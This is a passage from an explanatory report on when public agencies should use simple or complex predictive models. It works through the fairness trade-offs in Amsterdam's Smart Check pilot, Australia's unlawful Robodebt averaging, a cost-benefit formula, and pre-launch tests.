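| False positive rate | People wrongly flagged, by everyone not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | People wrongly flagged, by everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

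The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the false discovery rate, the share of flags that were wrong, which was higher for Dutch applicants.

The conflict arises because 60% of the non-Dutch cases had the label "investigation worthy", compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Let $\pi$ be that share, $r$ the recall and $d$ the false discovery rate. Then

$$\text{false positive share} = \pi r\,\frac{d}{1-d}$$

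If recall and the false discovery rate were the same for both groups, the false positive share would still be 27% higher for non-Dutch applicants. No model that wrongly flags anyone can equalise all three when $\pi$ differs between the groups.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. In this example, the number of wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants would have to fall from 61 to 47. If the model still correctly flagged the same 122 people, the false discovery rate would drop to 28% for non-Dutch applicants but stay at 40% for Dutch applicants, nearly doubling the gap between the groups. Lighthouse Reports found that the city's correction did widen this gap. Its general claim that reducing one kind of bias always increases another is too strong, since a poor model can often be improved on several measures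 at once. However, an agency still has to choose between measures of fairness.

All four measures also depend on the labels. If investigators were too quick to label non-Dutch applicants "investigation worthy", some of the 122 "rightly flagged" people were wrongly flagged, and none of the measures would reveal it. An agency that builds fairness into the training still has to choose one definition over the others. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), for example, adds a fairness objective to EBMs that uses statistical parity.

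### Reweighting and the 2023 pilot

Before using Smart Check on live cases, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men more often than women. The city checked its caseworkers too, which agencies rarely do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

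To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose 120 of 200 non-Western cases have the label "investigation worthy", compared with half of all cases. If the software counts each of those 120 as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 80 as 1.25, both groups total about 100, and the link between nationality and the label disappears. The city gave less weight to non-Western cases with the label and more to those without it, and did the reverse for Western nationals.

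The gap between Western and non-Western nationals almost vanished, and internal tests showed the model to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents and that reweighting made this worse. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that correcting for one characteristic could leave groups defined by several characteristics, such as migrant women, unprotected.

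In a pilot of about three months in 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 live applications. It could not refuse anyone. One employee checked each flag, a second investigated if necessary, and a third made the decision. Investigations rose instead of falling, and they were hardly more likely to find a problem than before. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It was also 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

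Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low and that raising it could easily have reduced the number of investigations. Nobody has fully explained the reversed bias. Chance may account for part of it, because 1,600 applications is a small sample for comparing groups. For example, if half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men, it would have wrongly flagged 22% more women than men. An unbiased model would produce a difference at least that large nearly one time in five.

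The pilot's manager wanted another 12 months to test and refine the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consulting firm Deloitte. Ending the pilot was reasonable, since the model was no better than the caseworkers at finding problems. But the screening was still unfair, because it went back to caseworkers whom the city's own tests had found biased, and nobody had corrected that bias.

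### What explainability achieved in Amsterdam

When Lighthouse Reports asked for the model, the city immediately handed over the code and documentation, and later shared several versions. The journalists could score a made-up applicant and see how each fact affected the result. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how the journalists instead wrote tests for officials to run on the real data and received only totals. This is how they found the bias against parents, which the city had not looked for.

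Using an EBM only partly explains how the bias was found. Counting wrong flags in each group requires only scores and outcomes, so it works equally well for an opaque model. Lighthouse Reports also analysed a more complex model in Rotterdam, after a much longer effort to get access. A simple system can also stay hidden for years. Lighthouse Reports' *Junk Science Underpins Fraud Scores* describes a spreadsheet that more than 100 Dutch municipalities used over two decades to score benefit recipients. The spreadsheet treated driving a taxi or living in a poor neighbourhood as a sign of fraud risk.

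Readable curves are also less useful to applicants than to experts. Tessa Cramwinckel, a researcher at the Dutch statistics office CBS, concludes in *Research into fair and explainable algorithms* that explainability usually means scientists can explain an algorithm to each other. An EBM can show an applicant that her four addresses raised her score, but she may still want to know why moving house should make her a suspect.

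Amsterdam's openness was unusual. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that researchers have independently evaluated few of the systems that public agencies use. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes an audit of a child-welfare model in Latin America. The audit found that the model missed about one in four children who were separated from their families. The institutions that commissioned the audit received it in March 2020 and never published it.

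Amsterdam was able to stop Smart Check in time because it had decided in advance to measure bias and effectiveness, and because an official was willing to act on the results. The readable model made the tests easier to discuss, but the city would have needed the same tests and willingness to stop with any other model.

### How Robodebt turned a true income into a false debt

Robodebt was simpler than Smart Check. Australia's welfare agency had each person's reported earnings for every fortnight on benefits, and the tax office had their earnings for the whole year. Under Robodebt, the agency divided the annual figure by the number of fortnights, recalculated the benefit and demanded repayment of the difference.

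In a hypothetical example with invented benefit rates, a woman looks for work for 13 fortnights of the year and has a job for the other 13. While looking for work, she has no income and receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. She could earn A$200 a fortnight without losing any of the benefit, and each further dollar would reduce it by 50 cents. Her job pays A$2,000 a fortnight, or A$26,000 for the year, and she stops claiming when it starts.

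| | 13 fortnights looking for work | 13 fortnights in the job |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| What she received in benefit | A$600 | A$0 |
| What averaging assumes she earned | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| What averaging says she should have received | A$200 | not claimed |

Averaging makes it look as if she received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights, so she gets a demand for A$5,200. She actually owes nothing. Her reports and the tax office's figure are both correct, and the false debt comes entirely from spreading her later wages over months when she had none.

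Averaging is reliable only for someone whose pay is the same all year. Peter Whiteford, who studied averaging for the Royal Commission, explains in The Conversation that steady pay is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic year and the tax year don't match. These are the people most likely to receive benefits for part of a year, so the error was predictable from the design.

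Robodebt made this worse by shifting the burden of proof to recipients. An investigator would normally need evidence that someone had been overpaid, but under Robodebt the person had to show that the averaged figure was wrong. The scheme covered payments going back to 2010–11, so this often meant finding old payslips. Someone who had lost them or had never seen the letter could end up with the debt anyway. Automation let the agency send demands to far more people than its staff could have investigated.

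### An unlawful rule and appeals that did not stop it

From July 2015 to November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It collected over A$750 million from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports. Some recipients went without food, and some died by suicide.

The rule was unlawful because the legislation did not allow the agency to decide entitlement in this way, and more accurate arithmetic would not have changed that. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the minister signed a document in February 2015 noting that the law might need to change, but the proposal that later went to cabinet did not disclose the use of averaging or mention any legal obstacle.

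Most people could follow the calculation, and APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme was already facing heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. People who appealed often had a good case. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous first-level tribunal decisions that rejected averaging. But each ruling cancelled only one person's debt, and the agency kept sending the same kind of demand to others. The government gave up the scheme only after a challenge in the Federal Court, which found it unlawful in late 2019.

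A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in a passage quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) concern the people and procedures around the software more than the software itself. For example:

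- Proposals to cabinet should include any legal advice on whether the law has to change first.
- The agency should generally not collect a debt while the person is disputing it.
- Senior officials should hear about tribunal cases that raise important legal questions, and the tribunal should publish its significant rulings.
- Agencies should explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear way to have them reviewed, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

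The government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020, before the inquiry uncovered further evidence. In June 2026 a judge approved a second settlement of A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, well above the debts it had tried to collect. The payments are due before the end of 2026 and will be tax-free, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

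### Would a more capable model have helped?

The best argument that an LLM would have helped is that it could have made the lawful calculation cheaper. Annual income was available instantly, but working out each fortnight's pay meant collecting and reading payslips. A current LLM could extract dates and amounts from millions of payslips and bank statements, and ordinary software could then apply the lawful rule to each fortnight. If that had been almost as cheap as averaging annual income, officials would have had less reason to average, and many people with uneven earnings would never have received a demand for repayment.

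This could have prevented many false debts, if staff checked the extracted figures and the agency still had to prove each debt. But a rule that stopped the software from raising debts based only on an annual total would have been a much simpler safeguard. Officials had plenty of warning that they needed such a rule, so the lack of a better model does not explain why the scheme ran for four years. A more complex model would also have made the error harder for recipients and their lawyers to demonstrate.

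In Amsterdam, a more flexible model trained on the same 3,400 cases would probably have learned the investigators' habits more closely. Rotterdam used a more flexible model, XGBoost. Officials must be able to explain how they select people, and Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* judged XGBoost too complex for that. Lighthouse Reports found Rotterdam's model biased against women, parents and people who weren't native Dutch speakers. Algorithm Audit recommends also investigating people chosen at random, which would give any model more representative data on how common errors are and who makes them.

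A capable LLM might have done better if it had compared the documents in each application instead of learning who had looked suspicious in the past. It could point out, say, a bank balance that doesn't match the declared savings, and an employee could confirm the mismatch in minutes. Amsterdam didn't test this, and it would have to measure whether the LLM misread some groups' documents more often than others. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, drew the opposite lesson from the pilot, that it had perhaps been a mistake to start with one of the most complicated systems.

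De Zwart would rather have the city use a model to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. That model would make mistakes too, but a person it wrongly selected would get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation.

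## Calculating whether a more complex model is worth it

Whether an agency should use a complex model at all can depend on whether a mistake leads to an unnecessary letter or an investigation, so it helps to combine costs and benefits in one calculation.

### The yearly net gain

Suppose an agency screens cases with a simple model and is considering a more complex one. The yearly net gain from switching is

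$$N\big[\,b\,d\,v-(1-b)\,w\,c-f\,r\,\big]-K$$

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | Decisions per year | 100 million |
| $b$ | Base rate | 1% |
| $d$ | Extra share of real cases caught | 10 percentage points |
| $v$ | Value of catching one | $200 |
| $w$ | Extra share of correct cases wrongly flagged | 0 |
| $c$ | Cost of a wrong flag | any |
| $f$ | Extra share of decisions that flip when someone resubmits or rewords the same facts | unknown |
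| $r$ | Cost of putting a flip right | $15 |
| $K$ | Added running cost | ignored |

One million of these cases are of the kind sought. The complex model catches 100,000 more of them, which is worth $20 million a year, or 20 cents per decision. At $15 a flip, the agency can afford one flip in every 75 decisions, so the gain vanishes once 1.33% of decisions flip. If catching a case is worth only $100, the limit is 0.67%. In general, the gain is positive only if

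$$f < \frac{b\,d\,v-(1-b)\,w\,c-K/N}{r}$$

Running costs of $5 million would lower the limit from 1.33% to 1%.

Language models can easily exceed these limits. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, a single new table layout changed 12–23% of row decisions, though an agency that lays out every claim identically would see fewer changes. Boosted trees give the same answer until someone retrains them, so a much smaller gain can justify using them. This matters for card fraud, where the base rate may be 0.08% and the same improvement would be worth only 1.6 cents per decision.

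Wrong flags can also cancel the gain, because nearly all cases are correct. If the complex model wrongly flagged an extra 0.5% of the 99 million correct cases, and each wrong flag cost $40, the loss would be $19.8 million.

An agency that counts only the flips people complain about will underestimate $f$, since most people never see a second answer. The cost $r$ should include only expenses caused by the inconsistency itself, such as appeals and repeat checks, because the first two terms already include any change in the number of mistakes.

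### What the formula leaves out

Some legal duties apply however large a model's benefits are. An agency might have calculated a large gain from Robodebt, but the scheme was unlawful. Before calculating whether a model is worth using, an agency should check that it is lawful and that people can get true reasons for its decisions.

The formula also adds up harms regardless of who suffers them. It counts 100,000 wrong flags as the same harm whether they fall on 100,000 people once each or on 10,000 people ten times each. The second is usually worse, because someone who repeatedly loses a benefit may run out of savings. Worn fingerprints cause this kind of repeated failure in Aadhaar.

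An average error rate also hides the risk of failures that affect everyone at once. A 1% chance of getting all 100 million decisions wrong produces the same expected number of errors, one million, as a steady 1% error rate. An appeals office might cope with a million errors spread over a year, but not with 100 million in a week. Either a supplier's update to an LLM or one wrong line in a written rule could cause such a failure.

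### Wisconsin's early-warning system

The value $v$ is based on the assumption that someone acts on a correct prediction and that the action helps. Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, which ran from 2012 to 2023, provides a test of this assumption. It estimated each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time by applying methods such as boosted trees to more than 40 facts about the student.

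*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton et al., 2023) checked the predictions of the state's dropout early warning system for about 215,000 students. The system ranked students by risk well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of students labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

To find out whether the labels helped, the team compared students just above and just below the score at which the label changed from moderate to high risk. These students were nearly identical apart from the label, so a difference in graduation rates would be an effect of the label. Those labelled high-risk were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the system may have helped a lot or not at all.

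One likely reason is that schools lacked the guidance or money to act on the scores. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state did not tell schools what to do with the scores and kept no systematic record of how schools used them.

The scores could also lead schools to help the wrong students. Among students whose real chance of graduating was 80%, White students had scores of around 0.35, while non-White students had scores closer to 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would have reached the White students first, although both groups were equally at risk.

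Perdomo and colleagues then tried a much simpler method, which ranked students using only facts about their schools and districts. Adding facts about individuals made the predictions slightly more accurate. But the simpler method identified groups of students just as suitable for help, assuming that help works about equally well for anyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, so an official could start there without scoring any students. Perdomo and colleagues caution that these results depend on Wisconsin's districts being segregated and may not hold in a place like New York City.

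*Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*, by Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, generalises this result with a mathematical model. In the model, individual predictions beat school-level or neighbourhood-level averages only when those units are fairly equal or the budget is large. If a few schools have most of the students at risk, a small budget is best spent on those schools. A larger budget also covers schools where most students are doing well, so predicting which students need help becomes useful.

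### Better predictions or more help

An agency can often help more people by adding staff than by improving its model. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two with a ratio:

$$\text{prediction-access ratio} = \frac{\text{gain from helping slightly more people}}{\text{gain from slightly better prediction}}$$

In his simplest model, this ratio equals $\gamma/\alpha$, where $\gamma^2$ is the share of the variation in people's benefit that the predictor explains and $\alpha$ is the share of people the programme can help. If the predictor explains 4% of the variation and the programme can help 2% of people, then $\gamma = 0.2$ and the ratio is $0.2/0.02 = 10$. In that case, expanding capacity is the better investment unless it costs more than ten times as much as an equal improvement in prediction.

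*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) applied the idea to records of about 275,000 German jobseekers. The goal was to identify the 15% who would be out of work for more than a year. CatBoost explained 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed. A decision tree with four levels of questions, which fits on one sheet of paper, found 1–8% fewer of the long-term unemployed than CatBoost did.

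Extra interviews can make up for that loss. Suppose an office registers 100,000 jobseekers a year, 15,000 of whom will become long-term unemployed. If it interviews the 25,000 people with the highest CatBoost scores, it finds 8,400 of those 15,000, or 56%. If it finds 5% fewer using the tree, it misses 420 people. In the German data, raising the share of jobseekers interviewed from 25% to about 40% raised the share found from 56% to 75%, so finding another 420 would take roughly 2,200 more interviews. The office can compare the cost of those interviews with the cost of running CatBoost.

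Better prediction is worthwhile when a system explains almost none of the variation, because even a crude model then improves greatly on chance. It is also worthwhile when predictions are nearly perfect and the office can interview about as many people as need help. Most social programmes fall between these extremes.

These results apply to programs that help people, not to those that punish them. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that an unnecessary interview does no harm, and Perdomo limits his claims to interventions that benefit most people who receive them. A benefits agency that doubled its fraud investigations would also investigate more claimants who had done nothing wrong.

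### Objections to predicting individuals' futures

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) objects to any system, simple or complex, that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and then makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. COMPAS is one example. The definition excludes coded eligibility rules because they involve no machine learning, face matching because it concerns the present, and Smart Check because it learned from investigators' past judgements.

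The paper makes seven objections:

1. A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be likely to leave school because the family is moving, and tutoring won't change that.
2. The data often measure the wrong thing, such as arrests instead of crimes.
3. The training data may come from different conditions. Some courts use a pretrial score from places where violent reoffending was more than ten times as common.
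4. Social outcomes are hard to predict.
5. Measures of fairness conflict, as they did in Amsterdam.
6. A proper appeals process uses up much of the time that automation saves.
7. People change their behaviour to get a better score.

Wang and colleagues examined eight prominent systems and found at least partial evidence for every objection in every system. They therefore want the public to presume such systems illegitimate until the developers answer the objections. "Partial" evidence includes findings about similar systems and the team's own reasoning, so this result is less conclusive than it sounds. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they make the milder claim that the systems "fail on [their] own terms".

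Replacing a complex model with a simple one mainly helps with appeals. A regression with two variables can still predict the wrong thing or learn from outdated data. Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives that avoid individual forecasts, such as published categories of need or a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) make the strongest case on the other side in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*. They argue that officials often rank cases badly, so even an imperfect prediction can do a lot of good. In New York City, judges jailed about 10% of the defendants who posed almost no risk and released nearly half of some very risky groups. A simulation suggested that an algorithm could cut pretrial detention by up to 40% without more crime or missed court dates.

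Ludwig and colleagues assume that judges using the algorithm would achieve a quarter of that, or about 1,000 fewer detentions a year. The average stay in the city's main jail is 115 days at $1,500 a day. If only 20% of that cost is avoidable, each detention prevented saves $34,500, or $34.5 million a year in total. If the tool costs less than that to build, the government saves money and fewer defendants are detained.

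The 20% is the weakest figure because staffing hardly changed as the jail's population fell, as Ludwig and colleagues note. If only 2% of the cost were avoidable, the saving would be $3.45 million. Ludwig and colleagues also compare the algorithm with judges, so their argument supports using predictions but not necessarily complex ones. They recommend further trials rather than immediate expansion, so their position is closer to that of Wang and colleagues than the papers' titles suggest.

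*Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* offers another reply to the first objection, which is to predict what would happen to a person with and without help. If the prediction is that help would benefit the person, officials have a reason for giving it that they can defend publicly. But this approach requires much better evidence about whether the help works, which Wisconsin did not have.

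### LLMs that write simple models

An agency can use an LLM to build a simple model and then leave the LLM out of the decisions. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, describe a system called CLIPPER that works as follows:

1. Software draws up to 100 past cases, favouring those that the existing rules explain badly.
2. The LLM writes one new rule as a short piece of code.
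3. The software tests the rule on all the past cases and gives it a weight.
4. It raises the importance of cases the rules still get wrong, and repeats the process.

The weight of a rule is

$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p+\epsilon}{q+\epsilon}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the weighted shares of past cases that match the rule and do or do not have the outcome, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A rule with $p = 0.20$ and $q = 0.05$ gets a weight of about 0.69. For a new case, ordinary software adds the weights of the matching rules to a fixed starting value and flags the case if the total is above zero. Identical facts therefore always get the same result.

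With 1,200 past cases, CLIPPER had an average error of 22.5% on seven datasets, including the COMPAS data, compared with 23.4% for an older rule-finding algorithm working from the same small samples. CLIPPER's advantage was much larger on text, such as spam messages and reviews. With 2,000 past cases, the older algorithm did slightly better on tabular data if it could use all the data at once. CLIPPER's models typically had about 5 to 14 rules, few enough for staff to read.

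Kumar and colleagues attribute the improvement to the LLM's background knowledge, because errors rose when they replaced the column names with arbitrary labels. That knowledge could include prejudice, for example about poor neighbourhoods, but staff can at least see and delete a rule based on it before it affects anyone. CLIPPER was still wrong in more than a fifth of cases.

Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, ask an LLM to propose items for medical checklists and use patient data to accept or reject them. Their checklist for the risk of death from cystic fibrosis has four items, each worth one point:

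- Lung function has fallen at least 15% from its five-year best.
- Lung function is at or below 50% of the predicted level.
- Lung function is at or below 30% of the predicted level.
- The patient has had at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital or 20 days at home.

Two points mean high risk. A doctor can apply this rule without a computer and see that anyone at or below 30% automatically qualifies. On two tasks tested with outside data, the method's checklists ranked patients better than established guideline scores did.

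LLMs help most when an agency has very few labelled cases. *FORESTLLM* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to design small forests of decision trees from a handful of examples. With four examples, the forests had an average AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.62 for an ordinary random forest. With 16 examples, the scores were 0.80 and 0.71. GPT-4o also chose the prediction at the end of each branch, so an agency with four examples would mostly be adopting the LLM's assumptions.

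Training a conventional model can also correct an LLM's tendency to recommend too much action. In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI*, Atkinson (2026) gave GPT-4o records of 800 online students. A reference rule recommended action for 30% of them, but GPT-4o recommended it for 73%. When prompted to hold back, GPT-4o recommended action too rarely. Boosted trees trained on past cases followed the rule closely. However, Atkinson wrote the rule and trained the trees to imitate it, so the experiment does not show that the trees' advice would help students.

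### LLMs that read documents for a fixed rule

An LLM can also turn documents into facts that a written rule then uses, much as UPI keeps a rule-based core behind its language model. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a system in which fixed rules check dates, maximum counts and billing codes that can't be used together. The LLM checks only whether the medical records support each item, and the system keeps the exact passages the LLM relied on. If no rule applies, the system records that it can't evaluate the item.

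The German central bank uses an LLM to check whether securities meet its eligibility criteria, according to *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026). The system rarely accepts an ineligible security but sends many eligible ones to staff, so most of its mistakes only take up staff time. The paper adds that simpler methods without an LLM may be enough for many such tasks.

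Ordinary software should continue to apply the rule. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that leading LLMs fail on legal rules with chains of exceptions, based on British Nationality Act cases written by an immigration solicitor. Its alternative translates the law into formal conditions that a solver checks. The solver also requests any missing facts and traces each result back to the legislation.

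Misread documents remain the main problem. If an LLM reads each field correctly 99.5% of the time and a rule needs six fields, about 3% of claims will contain at least one wrong figure ($1-0.995^6$). That is more than twice the flip limit in the worked example, though not every wrong figure changes the decision. The agency could ask claimants to confirm each extracted figure before the rule runs. It could also compare the figures with employers' returns and send any mismatch to a caseworker.

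### Official guidance in three countries

Governments use different tests to decide when generative AI needs special care.

| Guidance | What matters | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Playbook (February 2025) | The task | Avoid relying on generative AI alone for significant decisions, or where work needs high accuracy or a full explanation |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | The effect on people, at four levels | A person makes the final decision at the two highest levels |
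| US budget office memo on federal AI use (April 2025) | Whether the output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a route to appeal |

The British advice is the most specific about generative AI, so it is the most useful for choosing a model. The Canadian approach is better for deciding how much protection people need afterwards.

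None of the three shows how much extra accuracy would justify a less predictable model, so an agency has to find that out with its own tests.

### Five tests before launch

The agency should first build a simple baseline, the best short rule or regression it can make from the same data, and compare it with the complex model on cases from a later period. A neglected old rule is a poor baseline. The asthma rule at the Ottawa hospital, for example, did worse than flagging every child.

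The next step is a hidden trial run, in which both models score live cases without affecting anyone. Amsterdam did this with past applications before its pilot. Staff can check just the cases on which the two models disagree, without knowing which model flagged them, because the other cases do not affect the difference between the models. Checking a random sample would be inefficient at a base rate of 1%, since 5,000 cases would include only about 50 real ones, and a 10-point improvement in the share caught would mean catching only five more. Checking the disagreements gives the extra cases caught and the extra wrong flags per decision, which is enough for the formula, but not the number of cases both models missed.

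For the rewrite test, the agency resubmits the same cases, then changes the layout and wording without changing the facts. If the true flip rate is 1% and the limit is 1.33%, the agency needs about 2,400 cases to be reasonably sure the rate is below the limit. It should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

An appeal test checks whether people can get a wrong decision corrected. The agency could put a known error into each of 100 invented cases and give volunteers only the decision letters. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) points out that in California's food-assistance programme, the decision letter is often the only public explanation of how officials applied the rules. The agency should record how many volunteers find the error, how many get it corrected and how long that takes. The volunteers should include people with limited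 English and people who have never dealt with the agency.

The last test is a fallback drill, in which managers switch off the complex model on a busy day and staff continue with the simple baseline or by hand. Staff should also practise finding every case from the previous week and deciding it again, as they would have to after a faulty update. If that takes months, the agency should start with fewer cases.
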